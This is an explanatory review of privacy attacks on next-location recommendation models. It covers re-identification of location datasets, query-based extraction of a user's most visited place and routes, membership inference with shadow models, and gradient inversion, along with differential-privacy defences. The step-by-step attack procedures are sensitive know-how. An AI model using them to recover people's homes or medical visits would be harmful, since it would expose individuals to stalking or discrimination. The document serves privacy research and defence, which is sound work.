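# Privacy Risks of Next-Location Recommendation Models: Known Attacks and Defences

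## What does a next-location model learn, and what counts as a privacy leak?

A next-location model is a machine-learning model that uses the places a person has recently visited to score how likely they are to go next to each place it covers. Transport planners use these forecasts to anticipate demand, and review and map services use them to suggest places to go. A model built to make such suggestions is called a point-of-interest (POI) recommender, where a POI is any named place it can recommend, such as a café or a clinic. Developers train next-location models on records of where people have been, which show where someone sleeps, works and sees a doctor. A trained model can leak some of that information to people who never had access to the records.

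There is fairly little research on the problem. *A Survey on Point-of-Interest Recommendation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classed about 8% of the studies it reviewed as security research, while three quarters dealt with building better models.

### From check-ins to a ranked list

Suppose a user, Nadia, has a phone app that stores a check-in for each stop she makes. A check-in records that a user was at a place at a given time. One Tuesday, the app stores home at 06:40, the gym at 07:05, a café at 08:10 and a clinic at 09:00. These four check-ins, in time order, form a trajectory. The developer turns the trajectory into a training example by holding back the last stop. The model receives home, gym and café with their times, and is trained to give the clinic a high score.

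Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, treat such a model as a function, which in simplified notation is:

$$f_\theta(u;\ l_1, \dots, l_n;\ t_1, \dots, t_n) = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m)$$

The model takes as input a user u, the last n places that user visited (l₁ to lₙ) and the times of those visits (t₁ to tₙ). It outputs one raw score s, or logit, for each of the m places it covers. Its parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts.

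The model converts logits to confidence scores by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. In a town with five places, the model might predict Nadia's next location on a Tuesday with logits of 4.0 for the clinic, 2.5 for the library, 1.5 for home, 0.5 for the gym and −1.0 for the café. Its confidence is then about 75% for the clinic and 17% for the library. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the place the person went to next. This penalty is 0.29 at 75% confidence and 2.3 at 10%. If Nadia has a clinic appointment every Tuesday, the training data contains a similar example for each week, and training on each one raises the clinic's score a little further.

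Several kinds of model can serve as f. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026), an audit of how much such models memorise, tested examples from each main family. The Markov chain is the oldest and amounts to a table of counts, such as how often a trip from the gym to the café was followed by a visit to the clinic. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the visits one at a time and updates a running summary, with learned gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. Attention weights each earlier visit by its relevance to the current prediction, so a visit last Tuesday at nine can count for more than one yesterday evening. DeepMove adds attention to a recurrent network (the broader class that includes LSTMs), while transformers use attention throughout. Graph-based models treat places as nodes and trips as links, and build a numerical description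 of each place from its neighbours.

More recently, researchers have put a person's history into the prompt of a general-purpose large language model (LLM) and asked it to rank destinations. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, cites several papers which found that models that choose from a fixed list of place identifiers transfer badly between cities. This is to be expected, because each output of such a model stands for one particular place in the training data.

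A model can tailor its forecast to Nadia, rather than to an average gym-goer, in two ways. It may store a set of learned numbers for her user ID, and it may receive her past visits as input. The difference matters for privacy because the learned numbers are part of the model's parameters and remain even if the company deletes her check-ins, whereas visits sent with a query need not stay in the model.

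A person's past movements make their next location much easier to predict. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM on picking the next stop of 1,000 Shenzhen residents from 100 candidates. The LLM ranked the right place first in 5.6% of cases with no history from earlier days, and in 18.5% with six days of history. Adding age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable improvement. When the next stop was a place the person had visited before, ranking candidates by that person's own visit counts was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the LLM. For first-time destinations, the LLM was right 0.4% of the time, which is below chance. The test design probably explains some of that, because most of the wrong candidates were close by and the LLM tended to favour nearby places.

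Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, found the same dependence on repetition in models trained for the task. They sorted test trajectories by the share of their places that also appeared together in a single training trajectory. On check-ins from New York, DeepMove's top five predictions included the true next place in 5.1% of cases when the overlap was under 20%, and in 87.3% when it was over 80%. The gap was smaller for San Francisco taxis, at 19.2% and 60.9%. Plain Markov chains did about as well as the neural networks on several of the datasets. Luca and colleagues conclude that the models memorise trajectories. A milder interpretation is that people repeat their movements and the models have learned the repetition, though those repeated movements may be what a person wants to keep private.

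### Why removing names is not enough

Developers commonly replace names with arbitrary codes before training, but with location data this protects people much less than one might expect. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's position only by the hour and to the nearest antenna, yet four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. A colleague who has met Nadia once at the gym and three times at the café may know four such points about her.

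Uniqueness fell slowly as the data got coarser, roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution. By that rule, data ten times coarser would have about four fifths of the original uniqueness.

In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) measured unicity, the fraction of trajectories that are unique given p points chosen at random from each. With four points, unicity was 98% in three months of records from a million people. Using a statistical model fitted to those records, they estimate 93% for 60 million people. They also prove a lower bound of 22% for a population that size, assuming that people's trajectories are independent of one another, and even that would leave millions of people exposed. Critics had objected that 1.5 million people was too small a group and that a national dataset would hide individuals,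 and one estimate put uniqueness at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied the critics' method to 200,000 people, it forecast a two-point unicity of 30% for the full million, but the measured value was about 70%.

To identify the person behind a unique trace, someone must match it to outside knowledge, which requires real places and dates. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *Breaking Anonymity at Scale*, recovered both for YJMob100K, a public dataset of 100,000 people in Japan that Kouam and colleagues also use in their audit. Its publishers had replaced coordinates and dates with values relative to an undisclosed origin. Mishra and colleagues flipped and rotated the grid, compared its densities with public population maps and found that it fitted Nagoya. They then matched days of low activity to Japan's public holidays, which gave a start date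 of 15 September 2019. With that start date, a sharp dip in activity falls on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

After restoring the map, they inferred each person's home and workplace from night-time and working-hours visits, and found that 67,342 of the 100,000 people had a home-work pair that nobody else shared. They did not trace anyone. The result matters for trained models because an attacker who extracts a few places and times from a model, linked only to a meaningless user code, may be able to work out whose they are.

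### Four kinds of leak

Attacks on next-location models differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the attacker see the model's parameters or its gradients, which are the adjustments that training computes from the data.

In **data extraction**, the attacker recovers training records. Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model under Nadia's user ID and see the logits for every place. The attacker could be an advertiser with paid access, or an employee of a company that has deleted the check-ins but kept the model. They may want her most visited place, which is often home, or a whole route from a starting point they already know. This harms her directly if a stalker learns her address or an insurer learns about the clinic.

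In **membership inference**, the attacker already has a candidate record, such as "Nadia, clinic" or a complete trajectory, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The usual attack requires query access to the model and a dataset resembling the original training data. The attacker uses this dataset to train shadow models that imitate the target, including the candidate record in training for some and omitting it for others, and learns how the scores differ between the two cases. If the record is a visit to a clinic, confirming that it was in the training data also confirms that the visit took place.

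An attacker can also use a model's output to infer part of the input to a single query, which is called **model inversion**. Suppose an attacker sees the app recommend a pharmacy to Nadia and knows that her last stop was the café, but not where she was before that. The attacker runs the model with each possible earlier place and keeps the places that lead to the pharmacy, giving more weight to those that were likely to begin with. An apparently harmless recommendation thus discloses a stop the user never shared. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) calls this procedure attribute inference and reserves "model inversion" for recovering whole training images, but in work on mobility "model inversion" covers reconstructing parts of a user's trajectory.

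**Gradient inversion** is an attack on federated learning, in which phones keep their check-ins, train a shared model locally and send back only updates. The attacker, typically the server, has the current model and can read an individual update, and tries to recover the batch of check-ins that produced it. The attacker can start with made-up check-ins, compute the update they would have caused, and keep altering them until that update matches the real one. Sometimes there is an easier method. Many models store a separate row of numbers for each place, and a training step may change only the rows for places in the batch. In that case, the attacker can identify places Nadia has been from the rows that changed. If the attack works, she loses the protection that keeping her data on the phone was meant to provide.

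### When is a correct guess a leak?

A model trained without any of a commuter's records can still predict where that commuter will go next. For example, given their trip from a suburban station into the business district at eight in the morning, it might correctly rank a large office tower first. The commuter might find this uncomfortable, but the model has not leaked any of their records.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) defend this distinction in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a contribution to a dispute over the US census. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised, whether or not he took part in a study. Calling that a violation, they write, would "define science to be a privacy attack". On this view, we can tell whether a model leaks Nadia's data by comparing it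 with one trained on everything except her data. The model has leaked her data if it predicts the clinic and the other model doesn't, but if both predict it, the prediction comes from general patterns.

Many published attacks look weaker under this kind of comparison. Jayaraman and Evans measured how well attackers could infer a missing sensitive value with and without a model's help. In one experiment on Texas hospital records, the attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 similar records was right about 62% of the time without the model, 60% with black-box access and 64% with white-box access, so the model made little difference. With only 50 similar records, the figures were 24%, 33% and 50%. In that case the model gave the attacker knowledge about the population, which the attacker could use to infer facts about individuals.

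Jayaraman and Evans count this as a privacy risk too, even for people outside the training data. The two sides agree on what the attacker has learned but disagree on whether it counts as a privacy risk. An attack on a next-location model therefore needs a baseline, because "extracting" the central station from a model shows very little if half the city passes through it.

In mobility data, it is still hard to distinguish useful learning from a privacy leak. When a language model reproduces a stranger's card number, its confidence in the number is good evidence of memorisation, because the number is of no use for predicting ordinary text. Kouam and colleagues point out that trajectories are different, because the visits that improve accuracy are also the sensitive ones. For example, a good model of Nadia should predict her Tuesday appointment.

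Comparing models trained with and without Nadia's data also has a problem here. If the original model has learned numbers for her user ID, a model trained without her data can't make a forecast specific to her, so almost anything personal the original produces must come from her records. The comparison would therefore count the whole service as a leak. It seems more sensible to ask who receives the answer. When the app offers Nadia directions to her clinic, it is doing what she wanted, but if an advertiser sends the same query under her ID and gets the same answer, the advertiser has obtained medical information about her.

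### Measuring attacks and accuracy

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. For an extraction attack, it might be the share of users whose most visited place is among the attacker's first k guesses.

A membership inference attack scores each candidate record and labels it a member of the training data if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training records it correctly labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates. Plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

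An average like the AUC can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack recognises 5% of members with certainty and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is about 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, it identifies about 5.1% of members, roughly fifty times as many as guessing would, and an attacker can act on those results with confidence. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate alongside the AUC.

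The standard measure of a next-location model's usefulness is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true next place is among the k highest-scored. Hit ratio at k is the same thing when each test case has one correct answer. Some papers rank the true place against a sample of other places instead of the full list, and the choice of sample can affect the score more than the choice of model. In the Shenzhen study by Wang and colleagues, the same LLM ranked the right place first in 21.7% of cases when the 99 wrong candidates were near the user, and in 64.3% when they were popular places from across the city. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

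### Differential privacy

Attack results cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that holds against all of them, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. In the form given in the online textbook chapter *Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

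$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one unit of data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers normally choose a δ far below one divided by the size of the dataset. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

The definition limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "member". The inequality then limits the true-positive rate to at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of members, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so at the same false-positive rate the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. A model with such a large ε may still resist the attacks people have tried, but the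 evidence for that comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit of data. If the unit is a single check-in and Nadia contributed 300, the guarantee for her whole history can be as weak as 300ε, which is effectively no guarantee for most practical values of ε. Protecting everything from one user at the same ε takes more noise and usually reduces accuracy further. Whatever the unit, differential privacy by design allows a model to learn that people who leave the gym at eight tend to go for coffee, and an attacker can still apply that pattern to Nadia.

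## Can someone extract a person's places and routes by querying the model?

In laboratory tests, attackers have been able to extract single places, but only occasionally routes. Cai and colleagues presented two extraction attacks at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2024. In the first, the attacker tries to identify the place a person visits most, and in the best case the first guess was right for about half the users. In the second, the attacker tries to reconstruct a route of four places from a known starting point, and the first guess was right less than 8% of the time. How much of this counts as a leak depends on what an attacker could have guessed without the model, which the experiments only partly establish.

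### Finding the most visited place

Cai and colleagues' location attack, LocExtract, requires only a user's ID and permission to query the model. The attacker picks a random place from the model's list, which the user may never have visited, and asks where the user would go next from there, with the time set to midday. The model returns a logit for every possible destination. The attacker repeats this with other random starting places, averages the logits for each destination, and takes the destination with the highest average, or the top k for a shortlist.

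Suppose an attacker runs three of these queries under Nadia's ID and gets these logits for three destinations:

| Random starting place | Home | Gym | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Bookshop | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Station | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **2.00** | **0.87** | **0.87** |

On the second query, the model scores the café above home, perhaps because the café is next door to the bookshop and many people go from one to the other. Home still has a much higher average score.

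Splitting each logit into two parts helps to explain why averaging works. A neural network doesn't combine its inputs this neatly, so the split is only a rough picture:

$$s_l(u, \text{start}) \approx a_l(u) + b_l(\text{start})$$

Here a is how strongly the model ties user u to place l, and b is how strongly it ties the starting place to l for people in general. Over many random starting places, b averages out to the same value for every user, so any difference between users comes from a. If the model has learned a strong tie between Nadia and her home, it shows up in the average score. But the average of b is larger for popular places, so the attack is biased towards popular places whoever the target is.

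The attacker could also count how often each place comes top. Cai and colleagues compared the two methods and found that counting did about as well for the first guess but worse for shortlists of three or five. In the example, home gets two votes, the café one and the gym none, although the gym and the café have the same average. This suggests that counting does worse on shortlists because it ignores the model's predictions about second choices. But counting uses only the top answer to each query, so an attacker who wants just the first guess may not need the scores at all.

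Cai and colleagues got the idea for the attack from a pilot test in which they chose ten users at random and queried the model from 100 random places. The model returned the user's most visited place in 32.5% of queries, although those places made up only 18.7% of the users' data. They take this as a sign that the model "over-learns" favourite places.

It seems wrong to read much into that gap. A random starting place gives the model very little information, so its best single guess is the place the person visits most. A model that had learned only Nadia's exact visit counts would predict her most-visited place every time, even if it made up only a fifth of her visits. The pilot does show that meaningless inputs can still reveal the most-visited place, which is all the attacker needs.

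### Reconstructing a route

For the route attack, TrajExtract, the attacker also needs one place that the user has visited. They might have seen Nadia there, or have got it from the location attack. They then look for the route from that place with the lowest log-perplexity, which measures how improbable a sequence is according to the model. For a route that starts at l₀, it is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log p(l_i \mid u, l_0, \dots, l_{i-1})$$

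where p is the model's confidence in each stop, given the user and the stops before it. (Many authors divide the sum by the length of the sequence, but this makes no difference when all the candidates are equally long.) A low value means that the model gives the route a high probability, and models tend to give lower values to sequences they were trained on.

Trying every route would take far too long. With 4,556 places and three unknown stops, there are about 95 billion possible routes from each starting place. One query scores every possible next stop on a partial route, but scoring all the routes would still take about 21 million queries for a single user and starting place.

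Cai and colleagues use beam search instead. At each step, the attacker extends a small set of partial routes by one stop and keeps only the most probable ones. The number kept is the beam width.

Suppose the width is two and the attacker starts from Nadia's home. The model gives the gym a probability of 0.5, the café 0.3 and the library 0.2, so the attacker keeps the gym and the café. In the next round, the café follows the gym with probability 0.7, and the clinic follows the café with probability 0.6. These two partial routes have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.18, more than any alternative. In the last round, the first route continues to the clinic with probability 0.8, and the second returns home with probability 0.6. The finished routes have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.11, or log-perplexities of 1.27 and 2.23. The attacker's first guess is therefore home, gym, café, clinic, which matches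 Nadia's Tuesday route.

Beam search can miss likely routes. The attacker dropped the library in the first round, but if the two stops after it had been certain, that route would have finished second with a probability of 0.2. People who generate text with beam search also complain that its output is repetitive and resembles the training data, but Cai and colleagues point out that the resemblance helps this attack.

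### How often the attacks worked

Cai and colleagues ran their tests on New York check-ins from two location-sharing apps, Foursquare and Gowalla. The Foursquare records run from April 2012 to February 2013 and the Gowalla records from February 2009 to October 2010. They removed users and places with fewer than ten check-ins, which left 1,070 users and 4,556 places for Foursquare, and 1,419 users and 2,559 places for Gowalla. They then split each person's history into one-day trajectories and trained on 80% of them.

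The attacks targeted three models. GETNext is a transformer that also uses a map of how people in general move between places. LSTPM uses LSTMs to combine a person's long-term habits with their recent stops, and the third model is a plain recurrent network (RNN). The location attack used 50 queries per user. The route attack looked for routes of four places, including the known one, with a beam width of 50. A guessed route counted as correct only if it exactly matched a sequence in that user's training data. The figures below are percentages averaged over five training runs. "Top 1" means the first guess was right, and "top 5" means one of the first five was.

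| Dataset and model | Model's top-1 accuracy | Location attack, top 1 | Location attack, top 5 | Route attack, top 1 | Route attack, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, GETNext | 34 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Foursquare, LSTPM | 25 | 53.1 | 80.9 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Foursquare, RNN | 24 | 26.3 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Gowalla, GETNext | 16 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Gowalla, LSTPM | 15 | 42.9 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
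| Gowalla, RNN | 10 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With LSTPM on Foursquare data, a shortlist of five places included the most visited place for four in five users. A stalker could check all five in an afternoon. The most visited place may well be an office or a favourite café rather than the person's home, because people choose when to check in and most of these check-ins happened in the daytime.

Both attacks did worse on Gowalla, possibly because the models had less data to learn from (about 23 check-ins per user, compared with about 60 on Foursquare).

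Cai and colleagues observe that more accurate models generally leak more. The trend holds between the two datasets but is weak within each one. LSTPM was less accurate than GETNext on both datasets, yet it leaked far more favourite places. This may be because LSTPM keeps a summary of each person's long-term habits and has little else to base a prediction on when the starting place is meaningless. The summary did not help in reconstructing exact routes on Foursquare, where LSTPM leaked the least.

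The time in the query also mattered. On Foursquare, both attacks worked best with the time set to midday and got worse towards either end of the day. On Gowalla, they worked best around midday or in the late afternoon. Both patterns follow the hours when people check in, so an attacker can choose a reasonable time without knowing anything about the target. An attacker who wanted to know where Nadia sleeps might do better with a late-night query, but the experiments only measured how well the attacks found a person's most visited place overall.

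Longer routes were harder to extract because the known starting place has less influence on each later stop, and one wrong stop makes the whole route wrong. But a four-place route is close in length to the average one-day trajectory in these data, which had 3.6 check-ins on Foursquare and 4.5 on Gowalla.

Neither attack needs many queries. The location attack had a high success rate with just 50, so limiting users to a few dozen requests a day would delay an attacker by a day or two. For the route attack, a beam width of ten was enough. Cai and colleagues say this takes 1,000 queries, but their published algorithm seems to need only about 30, because it extends ten candidates in each of three rounds and each query returns scores for all the places.

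The attacks responded differently to overtraining. When Cai and colleagues kept training a model after its performance had levelled off, the route attack continued to improve, which is consistent with the model starting to reproduce exact training sequences. The location attack worked best when performance levelled off, then declined. Their explanation is that random queries bring out the general rules a model has learned, including a person's favourite place. If so, developers can't rely on careful training to keep favourite places out of a model, because a model learns them best when it is well trained.

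### A fairer baseline

Cai and colleagues compare their attacks with uniform guessing, which means picking a place at random from the full list. On Gowalla, uniform guessing finds the right place 0.04% of the time and the right four-place route about 0.00000001% of the time, so almost any attack would look good by comparison.

An attacker without access to the model could guess the most popular place in town for every user. If a large station is the most visited place of 3% of users, that guess is right 3% of the time, which is 75 times better than uniform guessing. The attack on the RNN on Gowalla recovered 3.2% of users' most visited places, so this kind of guessing could account for the entire result. The attack on LSTPM on Foursquare recovered 53.1%, which such guessing could match only if about half the users had the same most visited place among 4,556.

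The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for recommenders in general, which may suggest very popular items to people whose data was not used in training.

A stricter control is to repeat the attack on a model trained without Nadia's data, the comparison introduced earlier. For the location attack, this should give much the same result as guessing by popularity, since that model has learned nothing about her ID. An approximation that needs no retraining is to run the same queries under other people's IDs. If Nadia's supposed favourite place also ranks first for strangers, the result is weak evidence about her.

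For routes, such a model would be much harder for the attack to beat, because the starting place alone helps predict the later stops. Nobody has run that test on these attacks, but the accuracy figures allow a rough check. GETNext predicted the next stop correctly in 34% of test cases on Foursquare. If it did equally well at each of three stops in a row, and the stops were independent, it would get the whole route right 3.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the attack. The same calculation for the other five cases gives between 0.1% and 1.6%. Across all six, the attack's success rate was between 1.6 and 4.3 times the calculated figure. The comparison is crude, partly because several different routes from one starting place could count as correct. It suggests that the route attack recovers a few times more than ordinary forecasting would, and that its enormous advantage over uniform guessing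 comes mostly from the model's accuracy at predicting the next stop. However, the forecasts themselves draw on each user's past, so this doesn't prove that the routes are harmless.

Cai and colleagues don't report how these two attacks compare with guessing popular places or with attacking a model trained without the target user. The closest to a control is one of their tests of defences, on GETNext and Foursquare. When they masked or shifted nearly all users' most common places for training, the location attack's success rate fell from about 30% to 1%. Most of the correct guesses therefore seem to have depended on those records, although altering so many common places at once would also have changed which places the model treated as popular.

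Kouam and colleagues, whose audit includes extraction tests, compare each training trajectory with realistic trajectories that the model has not seen. These are a much better baseline than random places, but the researchers leave separating a place's general popularity from a user's personal pattern to future work. No one yet seems to have compared how well places and routes can be extracted with and without the model, as Jayaraman and Evans did for hospital records.

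It is also unclear how far these attacks apply to general-purpose language models that forecast from a history in the prompt. Such a model has no learned numbers for Nadia's ID, so random queries under that ID would reveal nothing about her unless a developer had also trained it on her check-ins. Kouam and colleagues exclude such models from their audit because developers have not fine-tuned them on the mobility data in question. The records at risk are then the ones in the prompt, and He and colleagues treat inferring what a prompt contains as a separate problem from inferring what was in the training data.

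## Can someone tell whether a visit or trip was in the training data?

Membership inference uses the model to check whether a guessed visit, such as Nadia's trip to the clinic, was in the training data. In tests by Cai and colleagues, attackers did this clearly better than chance, but they needed a second set of location data to practise on. A positive result is often weaker evidence than it looks, because most guesses about where someone has been are wrong.

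The earliest work on location data did not involve a next-location model. It targeted counts of how many people were in each place.

### Finding one person in a crowd

Mobile operators and map services often share hourly headcounts because these seem to hide individuals. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) tested that assumption with a guessing game. The attacker names a target. A challenger picks a random group of people that excludes the target, then tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target or another random person. The attacker sees the group's hourly counts for a week and guesses which of the two was added. The answer matters most when the group has something in common. For example, if the counts cover people with Alzheimer's disease, an attacker who learns that the target is included also learns the target's diagnosis.

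The experiments used four weeks of data from the 10,000 busiest travel cards on London's transport network in 2010, and three weeks of GPS traces from 534 San Francisco taxis. For each of 150 targets per dataset, the attacker trained a classifier to distinguish groups that included the target from groups that did not, using statistics such as the mean and variance of the counts at each place.

In one version, the attacker already knew where 1,100 of the London travellers, including the target, had been that week. The best classifier had an average AUC of 0.99 for groups of 10 and 0.83 for groups of 100, but it did little better than guessing for groups of 1,000.

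In another version, the attacker had seen earlier weeks of counts for the same groups and knew which groups included the target. The AUC was 0.99 even for groups of 9,500 commuters, compared with 0.57 for groups of 500 taxis. Pyrgelis and colleagues attributed this to commuters' regular habits. The results by day support this explanation, since the AUC for groups of 1,000 commuters was 0.97 on a Monday and 0.80 on a Saturday, while the day made no real difference for taxis.

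Habit may not fully explain the attack's success. When the attacker had studied different groups from the ones in the test, the AUC for 1,000 commuters fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Much of the success with large groups probably came from recognising a group whose membership the attacker already knew, rather than from detecting one commuter among thousands.

Large groups are still not safe. *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2019) replaced the earlier summary statistics with principal component analysis, which compresses the counts into the patterns that vary most. When the attacker had the first kind of prior knowledge, this raised the average AUC by 65% for London and 46% for the taxis.

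The 2017 experiments also tested differential privacy, against an attacker who could identify every member from the exact counts. The standard method adds random noise to each count, scaled to hide everything one person did that week. Even at ε = 10, a weak guarantee, it left the London counts wrong by about eight times their true value on average. A method that compresses each series of counts before adding noise did much better:

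| London counts, compressed before adding noise | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the counts | 70% | 3% |
| Cut in the attacker's advantage over guessing | 90% | 45% |

At ε = 10, the noise cut the attack's success by 45%, but by only 20% when the attacker trained on counts with the same kind of noise added. For taxis, the cut fell from 96% to 32%. A defence can therefore be much weaker against an attacker who knows how it works.

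### The likelihood-ratio attack

In their survey, He and colleagues distinguish user-level membership, which means that a person's data was in the training set, from interaction-level membership, which for a location app means that one particular visit was in it. Learning that Nadia's data was in the training set may reveal only that she uses the app.

To test for a single visit, an attacker can't simply check whether the model gives the place a high score, because a busy station gets a high score for almost everyone. The attacker needs to know what score to expect if the visit was not in the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2022, estimates this with shadow models:

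1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target record (the "in" models) and half without it (the "out" models).
2. The attacker queries every shadow model about the target record and notes the score. This is usually the confidence p rescaled to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the scores fall roughly into a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores.
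4. The attacker queries the real model in the same way and works out which distribution better explains its score.

The result is a ratio of two probability densities:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here s is the real model's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group of shadow scores.

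Suppose the scores for Nadia and the clinic average 2.0 in the "in" models and 1.0 in the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The real model's score is 1.8. That is 0.4 standard deviations below the "in" average and 1.6 above the "out" average, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.4^2/2}}{e^{-1.6^2/2}} = \frac{0.923}{0.278} \approx 3.3$$

A score of 1.8 is about 3.3 times as likely if the visit was in the training data as if it wasn't.

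The attacker must also choose the score above which to label a visit or trip as a member of the training data. With these two distributions, a threshold of 1.8 would correctly identify 66% of members and mislabel 5.5% of non-members as members. Raising the threshold to about 2.55 would reduce the share of mislabelled non-members to 0.1%, but only 14% of members would be identified.

The "out" models provide a control that the extraction experiments lacked. If the station scores highly whether or not Nadia's visit was in the training data, the two distributions overlap and the ratio stays close to 1.

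### Testing a place or a trip

Cai and colleagues had to adapt the attack because a query to the model must include earlier stops and times as well as a user and a place. An attacker who only suspects that Nadia went to the clinic doesn't know those stops or times.

In their location attack, LocMIA, the attacker queries the model under Nadia's ID from 10 random places at each of 10 evenly spaced times of day, and records the model's confidence that she will go to the clinic next. For each time, the attacker averages the results over the 10 places to reduce the effect of any one starting point, then keeps the highest of the 10 averages. If the average confidence is 2% at 07:12, 9% at 09:36 and lower at all other times, the attacker keeps the 9%. The 09:36 queries give the highest average because that time is the closest to Nadia's nine o'clock appointment.

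Taking the highest of 10 averages raises the score slightly even for places she has never visited. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the attacker scores the shadow models the same way, so the "out" scores rise too. The "in" models must train on a trip that includes the clinic, so the attacker makes up trips for them.

The trajectory attack, TrajMIA, is simpler because the attacker starts with a complete trip, including its times. To test whether Nadia's Tuesday trip was in the training data, they give the model her home and note its confidence in the gym. They then give it her home and the gym and note its confidence in the café, and so on to the clinic. The trip's score is the average confidence over all the steps.

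Both attacks used 64 "in" and 64 "out" shadow models, and adding more improved the results. An attacker can reuse the same shadow models for many targets instead of training new ones for each. The location attack sent only 100 queries to the real model, and using fewer starting places made little difference.

### How well the attacks worked

Cai and colleagues attacked the same three models and two New York datasets as in their extraction experiments. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, taking the non-members from the 20% of trajectories held out of training. They plotted true-positive against false-positive rates, focusing on low false-positive rates, and both attacks clearly beat guessing. Against the strongest defence they tried, the location attack still found up to a fifth of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, and that defence made the recommendations much less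 accurate.

The plain recurrent network was sometimes easier to attack than the two more advanced models. Cai and colleagues suggest that the advanced models make better use of exact times and places, which the attacker doesn't know and so can't reproduce in the shadow models.

Both attacks kept improving as the model trained, even after its performance had levelled off. The search for a person's favourite place worked best when performance levelled off, then got worse. Stopping training early should therefore help more against membership inference than against that search. The pattern also fits Kouam and colleagues' view that memorisation is the common cause of leaks through queries.

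The location attack worked better than the trajectory attack, and longer trips were harder to identify than short ones. Cai and colleagues point out that the models learn to predict one place at a time, and argue that each extra stop adds randomness to the score. The second point is not fully convincing, since averaging several noisy scores normally reduces the noise. A more likely problem is that many steps in a trip are easy to predict from other people's movements or the user's other days, so "in" and "out" models give them similar scores. Including these steps in the average weakens the evidence from the unusual ones. If only the clinic visit sets Nadia's Tuesday apart, averaging over three steps cuts the difference to a third.

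Repetition may also have helped the location attack. A user-place pair counts as a member if it appears anywhere in the training data, so the members include places that people visit every week. A non-member pair has to be missing from 80% of the person's trips, so it is more likely to be a place they went to once. Part of the attack's success could therefore come from distinguishing places people visit often from places they visited once, which is easier than detecting whether the model trained on a particular visit.

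### What the attacker needs to know already

An attacker can train shadow models of a photo classifier on similar photos, but shadow models of a next-location model need trips through the same city that cover the same list of places. If the target model stores learned numbers for each user, the shadow models also need some data for Nadia's ID, or their predictions for her will mean very little.

An advertiser who has only query access is unlikely to have such data. A data broker, a rival app, or an employee who kept an old extract of the company's records might have it. But anyone with that much information about Nadia may already know about the clinic. The attacks on headcounts have the same limitation, since their first version assumes that the attacker knows the target's movements during the week in question. The extraction attacks are the more realistic threat from an outsider because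 they need no second dataset, though they recover less specific information.

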